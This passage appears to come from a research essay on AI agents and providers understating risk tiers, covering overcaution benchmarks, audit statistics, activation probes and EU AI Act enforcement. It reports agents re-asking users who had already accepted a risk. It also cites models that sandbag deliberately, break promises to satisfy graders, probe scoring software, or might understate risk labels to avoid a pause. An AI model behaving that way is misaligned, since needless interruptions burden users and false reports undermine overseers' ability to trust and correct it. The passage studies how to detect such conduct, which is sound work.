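The behaviour closest to labelling an action high risk is asking the user to confirm it again. In tasks where the user had already accepted a risk, agents sometimes asked again, reopened the question or made a backup anyway. The combined rate of these behaviours averaged 19.3% and ranged from 5.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 70.7% for Claude Opus 5. An agent built on Opus 5 might therefore interrupt its user too often, while the same software with another model might do so too rarely.

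Luo and colleagues deliberately based their test situations on 5,574 passages from 18,922 real coding sessions in which an agent had been too careful. The results therefore show how agents behave in situations known to provoke overcaution, not how often they are overcautious in ordinary use.

Most of the precautions, such as running the tests three times or adding an extra backup, also don't require the agent to wait for approval. Training could teach a model both to take these precautions and to avoid pausing for approval, since extra checks may raise its score while pauses lower it. ParanoiaEval is therefore strong evidence that current agents are not generally careless, but weaker evidence that their risk labels are high enough.

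Agents' risk labels might fall in future if companies train agents on user ratings. Luo and colleagues had 20 developers rate 800 runs that had all completed the task. On a five-point scale, the developers gave runs with needless precautions an average of 2.58 and runs without them 3.85. They would have accepted the first kind unchanged in 38% of cases and the second in 78%. Training agents on ratings like these would reduce needless confirmation requests. It may also reduce necessary ones, because a user who approves a request and sees nothing go wrong can't easily tell whether the interruption was justified.

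A model can take fewer needless precautions without missing more risks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of needless precautions in ParanoiaEval, 11.2%, and the lowest overall rate of unsafe actions in AURA-Eval, 16.9%. The two tests use different tasks, and one model doesn't establish a pattern. But the same model would be unlikely to rank best on both if models differed only in their overall level of caution.

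### Training agents to label honestly

In the training example, checking more labels and penalising the false ones would improve the labels only if the grader were accurate on both safe and risky actions. Penalising only low labels can push the model to overstate risk. Suppose an action is safe, so an honest low label earns the full point, but the grader wrongly treats that label as false with probability f and deducts 1. A needless high label earns 0.9, so if f is above 10%, the model does better by marking safe actions as risky. People would then face a stream of pointless requests, and users of coding agents already approve almost everything they see.

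Another approach is to train for honesty in general and hope that it carries over to the risk labels. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting traits such as truthfulness improved its models' results on a broad set of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models, using 100 steps of GRPO. The main results held on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, including in areas the training had not covered.

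Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results on the other models they tried. They suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough to improve those models, and that the newer ones had less room to improve. The method is therefore promising but unreliable. Even a model that scores better on tests of truthfulness may label a command it is about to run as less risky than it is, much as the models in the study by Tang and colleagues took risks they could identify.

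*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether agents' reports about themselves match their behaviour, though it applies only loosely to agents labelling their own risk. In the study, 800 agents played a game in pairs, each choosing how much danger to accept for a larger reward. After each round, the agents divided the credit or blame. How an agent divided credit or blame was largely unrelated to how far it had adjusted to its partner, and Okada and colleagues warn against relying on self-reports for oversight.

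But in their data, agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, to about the same extent as people do. The agents' reports therefore did reflect their behaviour on the question most relevant to a risk label. However, all the agents ran on one older model, Llama 3.3 70B, and judging a past round is easier than rating an action before it happens.

### Three explanations for a label that is too low

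A model may give an action a false low label because it is poorly calibrated and misjudges the risk, which is the agent's version of honest misclassification. In learned understatement, training has favoured low labels because they score better, whether or not the model recognises the risk. In deliberate understatement, the model recognises the risk and chooses a low label to avoid the pause.

The three look identical in a log file, but they should respond differently to changes in the conditions.

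| Explanation | What should change the labels | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Poor calibration | Better guidelines, clearer information about the action | Models miss many risks in other agents' runs and in their own (Tang and colleagues; Shang and colleagues) |
| Learned understatement | Training in which pauses cost more or checks are rarer | The mechanism is well supported for other traits (Soubki and colleagues; *Beam Model Technical Report*) |
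| Deliberate understatement | The model's beliefs about whether a label causes a pause and whether anyone checks it | Some models knowingly break promises or hide results (Højmark and colleagues) |

Poor calibration has the most direct support. Models regularly fail to recognise risks in concrete situations, and a model that doesn't recognise a risk can hardly label it correctly. Even here, we can only infer how models would label real actions, because Tang and Shang and their colleagues asked them to judge or choose actions, not to fill in a field that controls approval.

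The experiments cited for learned understatement show that reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, and sometimes also behaviour that merely accompanies it. They don't show that companies train current agents in environments where a high risk label lowers the score. If the label doesn't affect the score, the direct pressure in the example is absent and only the weaker, indirect pressure remains.

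AI models do sometimes make deliberately false reports. The late version of o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing between its promise and the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos. A model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Deliberately understating a risk label would likewise be a false report made to avoid scrutiny. But one case can't show how common such behaviour is, and an agent that marks a routine deletion as safe has much less to hide than that model did.

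A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give an agent commands that experts have judged risky. In a random half of the runs, a high label would pause the work, and in the other half the software would only record it. The agent would have to know which rule applied. If the share of low labels were the same in both halves, the agent would not be responding to the prospect of a pause. If the share were higher where high labels caused pauses, poor calibration alone couldn't explain the difference.

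Repeating the test on versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training had lowered the labels. This second comparison is needed because a habit learned in training might appear in both halves of the experiment, even the half where a high label has no downside for the agent. About 1,100 risky commands in each half would usually be enough to detect a rise in false low labels from 20% to 25%. An agent can produce that many quickly, so most of the work would be getting experts to agree on which commands are risky.

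## Ways to detect an understated AI tier

Researchers can rerun an agent's tasks under different rules and compare the tiers it assigns. They can't rerun a provider's decision when it classified its hiring tool once, before launch, so an authority has to check that claim afterwards. It can audit claims at random, compare them with records that other people hold, or search the filings for odd patterns. Only random audits can estimate how often tiers are understated, while the other two methods help the authority decide where to look.

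### Random audits

Suppose providers have registered 1,000 systems as exempt under Article 6(3). An authority draws 100 of them by lot, requests the written assessments, tests the software and concludes that 12 are high-risk. Its best estimate is that 12% of all the exemptions are wrong, but a different draw might have turned up 8 or 17. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of plausible rates:

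(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of audited systems that were misclassified, n is the number of audits, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.12 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 7% to 20%, or 70 to 200 of the 1,000 systems. To estimate the share within 3 percentage points, the authority would have to audit about 310 of them. In 2018 guidelines, the White House asked federal agencies to estimate improper payments with that precision, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) note in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*.

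To turn the 12% into a rate of understatement, the authority also needs the number of systems that providers correctly declared high-risk. If that number is 180, about 300 systems belong in the higher tier, and providers understated the tier of 40% of them. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be from 28% to 53%.

These figures assume that the auditors are always right. If they missed a fifth of the false exemptions and wrongly rejected one valid exemption in 20, a true rate of about 9% would produce the observed 12%. According to DLA Piper, New York City's reviewers missed most of the potential problems that state auditors saw in employers' bias audits, and they had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

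The AI Act leaves some doubt about whether an authority may audit at random. Random selection is hardly the "sufficient reason" that triggers an evaluation under Article 80. But the article also allows "appropriate checks" that take account of the EU database. An authority could treat random audits as such checks, and open a formal evaluation only where it finds signs of, say, a ranking function.

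### Why targeted audits find more but give no rate

An authority that wants to catch as many false exemptions as possible will start with suspicious systems. Suppose it flags 100 of the 1,000 systems, and 60 of those have false exemptions, as do 54 of the other 900. Auditing the flagged systems would expose 60 false exemptions, while 100 random audits would expose about 11. But the 60% rate among flagged systems would overstate the 11.4% rate among all 1,000, and the authority would learn nothing about the 54 false exemptions it had not flagged.

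The US tax agency, the IRS, runs two audit programmes. Henderson and colleagues explain that one examines about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and the other collects money by auditing returns that look risky. The IRS doesn't use the risk-based audits to estimate misreported income.

Counts from targeted audits also depend on where the auditors looked. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) finds that how the IRS chooses whom to audit does not match rates of misreporting. After budget cuts, the audit rate for people earning $1–5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016. The number of evaders caught in that group could have dropped sharply even if just as many people were evading taxes.

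An authority can combine the two aims if every system keeps a known chance of selection. In the example, it could audit 50 of the 100 flagged systems and 50 of the other 900. It would expect to find 30 false exemptions in the first group and three in the second. Each flagged system stands for two, and each unflagged one for 18, so the estimated total is

30 × 2 + 3 × 18 = 114

This gives the correct rate of 11.4%, and the authority catches about three times as many false exemptions as it would with purely random audits. But the estimate is less stable, because one more or one fewer case among the unflagged systems changes it by 1.8 percentage points.

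Henderson and colleagues tested a more refined version on IRS data. It found about as much unpaid tax as methods designed only for that purpose, and its estimates of the total were unbiased but noisier. When they instead chose the returns with the highest predicted misreporting and used a model to estimate the rest, the estimates of the total were substantially biased.

### Systems that nobody registered

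The IRS's random sample represents people who file tax returns, so it can't measure evasion by those who file nothing. Similarly, a sample of registered exemptions misses providers that never registered. To find them, an authority needs to sample from another source, such as app stores, trade catalogues or public contracts.

*The regulatory status of health apps that employ gamification* (Freyer, Wrona and colleagues, 2024) examined 69 apps that used elements of games, such as points or badges, drawn from the top free and paid health apps in app stores in the five largest EU countries. An expert panel judged that 27 were medical devices under EU law and that 21 of these, or 78%, were on the market without the required approval. The panel considered another ten apps potentially non-compliant. A sample of approved devices would have missed almost all of these apps.

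The 78% doesn't carry over to AI providers, because the sample was small and covered one kind of popular app. The panel's reviewers also often disagreed, scoring between 0.33 and 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On eight apps, reviewers split between "not a medical device" and Class IIa, which requires outside assessment. An authority that samples AI systems should therefore have several people classify each one independently and report how often they agree.

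Researchers have used similar lists for AI products. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* identifies more than 1,000 customised health chatbots in OpenAI's GPT store. Over half used the title of a health profession in their name or description, and none had approval as a medical device in the US, the EU or Australia. Many may not have needed approval, so they are candidates for review rather than confirmed violations.

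### Records that contradict the declared purpose

Once an authority has a system to examine, it can compare the provider's declared purpose with what other records show. For the hiring tool, a mismatch could arise in several ways:

| Record | What might contradict the provider | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | An advertisement promises a ranked shortlist | The sales team described a feature that never went on sale |
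| Procurement files | An employer's tender asks for automatic scoring | The employer never switched the scoring on |
| Cloud-computing bills | Processing costs are far higher than filing CVs would require | The same account pays for other products |
| Complaints | Applicants receive rejections minutes after applying | The employer added its own automatic rule |
| Whistleblowers | An employee says managers asked for a misleading description | The employee saw only part of the product or holds a grudge |

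A US regulator has already used a company's marketing as evidence against its declared purpose. WHOOP, which makes wearable fitness trackers, offered a feature that estimates blood pressure and treated it as a wellness product, outside the rules for medical devices. In July 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the company a warning letter. According to Orrick's *Will FDA’s Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025), the agency cited WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade" insights as evidence of a medical purpose. It also argued that estimating blood pressure is inherently not low-risk, which WHOOP disputed.

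The FDA closed the case in June 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) says that WHOOP had changed the product and its labelling, and that the agency did not intend to enforce the device rules, consistent with its updated guidance. An outsider can't conclude from this outcome that WHOOP had understated its tier, because both the product and the guidance had changed.

A product's marketing can also contradict its disclaimer. *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* compares the product overview for Woebot, a mental health chatbot, with its disclaimer. The overview promised "evidence-based behavioral health solutions", while the disclaimer said the app was not intended to diagnose, monitor, treat or prevent any disease. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an authority would read such texts together and could not simply accept the disclaimer.

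Procurement files can help detect an understated tier because the buyer writes part of them. In *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, the journalist Zou (2026) compared New York State's first AI inventory with contract records and public statements. Only 13 of about 100 agencies had reported any AI that directly affects the public, and together they reported 19 programs. Contract records showed that the State Police use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats, but the inventory lists it only for another agency. The inventory also omitted facial recognition that the motor vehicle department has used since 2010.

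The state lets agencies ask to keep tools off the public list for privacy or safety reasons, and neither the police nor the state's technology office would say whether the police had submitted anything. A contract for an unlisted tool can therefore show that the public list is incomplete, but not that the agency hid the tool from its overseer.

*Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* describes a wider search covering AI scribes, which write up medical consultations. In November 2025, its researchers combined vendors' claims with records from British health service procurement portals and the national register of medical devices. An authority could do the same for hiring tools, using public employers' contracts and the EU database.

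Cloud bills are more useful for checking tiers based on training compute than tiers based on purpose. Suppose a developer paid for 10 million chip-hours on chips that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. At 20%, it is about 7 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The bill may also include computing for customers. It therefore makes a claim of 10²⁴ implausible, but it can't show whether a claim of 9 × 10²⁴ is true.

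Complaints depend on people noticing the system and knowing where to complain. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reports that New York City still had no formal process in 2026 for public concerns about the AI its agencies use. A new city office meant to create one was due by June, but by August the city had announced little beyond six budgeted positions. Applicants may also never learn that software ranked them, so a low number of complaints about a tool is weak evidence that its provider classified it correctly.

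Whistleblowers are most useful for establishing intent, which an authority must prove before it can impose an immediate fine under Article 80. Testing the software can't show why the provider chose its label, but an internal message asking staff to avoid the word "ranking" might.

Companies will adapt if they know which records an authority uses. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) models a tax agency that sorts firms into classes using outside data, then audits the classes where an extra audit is worth most and may leave others unaudited. Firms then have a reason to manipulate the data, so the model also includes checks on the data. For hiring tools, this means asking customers for the brochures and contracts they received instead of relying on the provider's current website.

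### Statistical screens

A statistical screen checks many filings at once for patterns that are unlikely under honest reporting. For a scored questionnaire such as Canada's, an authority can use a density test. Suppose 29 of the 40 projects near the 50% cut-off fall just below it. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If half the projects would otherwise have been on each side, about nine have moved down. The test doesn't show which of the 29 moved, or whether their departments made the projects safer or slanted the answers.

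When providers write out their reasons, software can search for near-identical justifications. Because the July amendments removed the summary of grounds from the EU register, an authority would first have to request the written assessments. It could then group texts that share long passages and read each group alongside the product descriptions. Matching wording is most suspicious when the products do different things, because one explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

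Providers may have copied their wording from the same law firm's template, from the Commission's examples, or from an online compliance checker, a tool that assigns a system a legal category based on the user's answers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) finds that these tools sometimes misclassify systems, and that differences in their wording affect how they treat biometric systems. If 40 providers relied on the same faulty checker, their assessments could all contain the same honest mistake, and correcting the checker would be the quickest remedy.

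The third screen compares how often different firms or advisers claim the exemption. The EU form includes the details of anyone who files for the provider, so an authority could identify frequent filers. It would also need to count the systems that each one registered as high-risk. Suppose 80% of all entries claim the exemption, but one adviser claims it for 38 of 40 clients. The chance of 38 or more is about 0.8% if that adviser's clients are typical. But among 200 such advisers, one or two would reach that number by luck, and others may reach it because they specialise in simple office tools. The authority should use the result to decide which files to audit, and include some files from ordinary advisers for comparison.

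### Relabelling an agent's actions

Auditors can adapt a random audit to an AI agent by sampling its logged actions and having independent reviewers rate their risk without seeing the agent's labels. Suppose an agent ran 10,000 commands and marked 500 as high-risk, all correctly. Reviewers check 400 of the other 9,500 and find that eight, or 2%, were also high-risk. That suggests the agent understated about 190 actions, or roughly 28% of its high-risk actions. Because the sample contained only eight such cases, the 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 16% to 43%.

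Reviewers need the full command to check an agent's label. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk levels to tools combined with specific inputs, because the same tool can be harmless or dangerous depending on how it is used. For example, deleting files that match a narrow filter is less risky than deleting everything, but a log that records only "delete" doesn't show which one the agent did.

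Reviewers also have to record the actions they find safe. *InfraBench* (2026) examines logs from 515 runs in which agents managed computer infrastructure. The reviewers flagged 27 actions, including three destructive file operations and 22 attempts to probe the test's scoring software. But the surviving records contain only flagged actions and don't show how many other actions the reviewers checked. *InfraBench* therefore states that its counts are not "a calibrated risk rate".

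AI models can rate actions when there are too many for people to rate. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated the risk of 998,481 randomly chosen agent actions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A random sample of 1,000 actions would include about eight of these, so an auditor should sample deletions and outgoing messages more heavily and weight the results accordingly, as in the combined tax audits.

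Anthropic's study was designed to describe how people use agents, not to check the agents' own labels. Its researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons, and Claude saw each action without the longer sequence it belonged to. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. If an auditor uses a similar model to check an agent's labels, both models may miss the same dangers, so people should also rate part of the sample.

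### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) broke an agent's activations down into features that people can inspect, then trained a probe on those features to predict the risk of the agent's next action.

The probe classified 90.3% of actions correctly for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 88.5% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. These figures look better than they are, because most actions were low-risk. The results for the OpenAI model show the problem:

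| True risk | Probe said low | Probe said medium | Probe said high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (876 actions) | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium (42 actions) | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| High (69 actions) | 17 | 3 | 49 |

Rating every action "low" would have been correct 88.8% of the time, only 1.5 percentage points less often than the probe. The probe is still more useful, since it identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions. But it rated 17 high-risk actions "low" and correctly identified only 24 of the 42 medium-risk ones. A monitor that paused the agent whenever the probe's rating was "high" would have missed 20 high-risk actions and paused the agent needlessly for 20 others.

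The "true" risk levels are also approximate, because Tatsat and Shater assigned them using groups of keywords. Some of the features most useful to the probe concerned passwords and logins, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise risky-sounding topics. It also transferred less well to a second dataset with different tools.

To detect understatement, a developer could compare the probe's reading with the agent's label and send disagreements to a person. The agents in this study didn't label their own risk, so the study can't show how well this would work. Even if the label were too low, a disagreement wouldn't prove that the agent had knowingly chosen a false one, because information about risk can be present in a model's activations without influencing what the model writes. A company that uses a closed model through the developer's servers also can't normally see the activations,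 so it would have to rely on the developer to run the probe.

Another option is to take the decision away from the acting agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a separate model to judge the agent's actions.

### Making understatement less worthwhile

Better detection makes a provider more likely to be caught understating a tier. An overseer can also change the scheme so that a provider gains less from a false claim or can't make one alone.

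If the high tier were the default, a provider would need approval before using the lower one. In the example with 80 high-risk hiring tools and 920 others, an authority would have to review 920 valid applications, while about 74 credible random checks would deter strategic understatement. At two working days each, the 920 reviews would occupy about eight full-time staff for a year. If the reviewers wrongly rejected 5%, 46 harmless tools would also have to meet the high-tier duties. Small firms would find the wait hardest, because they may have no other product to sell.

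The default class for medical software in Europe is already fairly high. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into Class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by a notified body, an independent certifier. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) cites manufacturers' reports that the regulation's demands had led them to delay or cancel products, and that some were considering leaving the EU market. Manufacturers have an interest in lighter rules. Their reports also concern the whole regulation, so the default class explains only part of the burden.

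In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making Class I the default for medical software, with higher classes for software that informs or drives care in more serious situations. Freyer and colleagues expect few products to stay in Class I, because the detailed rules would put most of them in a higher class. They also warn that the vague distinction between informing and driving care would now matter at the Class I boundary, where a mistake carries greater risk. A manufacturer that wrongly chose Class I could avoid review by a notified body.

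Graduated duties reduce the difference in cost between neighboring tiers. If an overseer split a €40,000 step into two steps of €20,000, a provider near one boundary would save only half as much by understating its tier. A provider that belonged in the top tier could still save the full €40,000 by claiming the bottom one. The extra boundary would also create more borderline cases for providers and inspectors to argue about.

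The EU has eased duties by company size. In their July amendments, the European Parliament and Council extended a simplified way to set up quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. They also extended some other relief to small mid-caps, so that duties increase less abruptly as firms grow. This lowers the gain from understatement among smaller firms, where in theory it should be greatest. The drawback is that people who apply for jobs through a small firm's tool get less protection, even though its ranking can harm them as much as a large firm's.

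If providers published their reasons for claiming an exemption, competitors, customers and researchers could compare those reasons with the product. This remedy would add the least work for providers, who must write an assessment anyway, and it would cause no delay. Restoring the deleted summary to the EU register would be a simple way to do it. Some providers would copy wording that no one had challenged, and others would worry about revealing how their product works. A short explanation of why the exemption applies should rarely require trade secrets, so worries about disclosure justify allowing redactions rather than keeping all the reasons private.

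Outside classification stops the provider from controlling the answer only if the provider doesn't control the classifier. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully when plants no longer chose and paid them. A central fund could likewise pay the people who classify AI systems, but someone would have to finance it, and a flat fee would burden small firms most. Notified bodies for medical devices already have limited capacity, according to Freyer and colleagues, so requiring outside classification of every AI system could cause long queues.

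Sending only disputed cases to an outside body would cost less. The medical device proposal would let manufacturers and notified bodies ask public authorities to settle disagreements about a product's class, and the authorities could consult an expert panel. But a manufacturer that puts its own software in Class I normally has no notified body to disagree with it. For AI exemptions, the authority would have to start some of the disputes itself, using random audits and mismatches it finds in outside records.

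Even a correct classification can become outdated as customers use a product in new ways. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a British exercise on this problem, using TORTUS, an AI scribe that its maker had declared a Class I device. Participants examined how new functions, links to other systems and real-world use could change its class. An outside classifier would need to review a hiring tool again after major updates. Otherwise, a provider could obtain the lower tier for a simple filing tool and add candidate ranking later.
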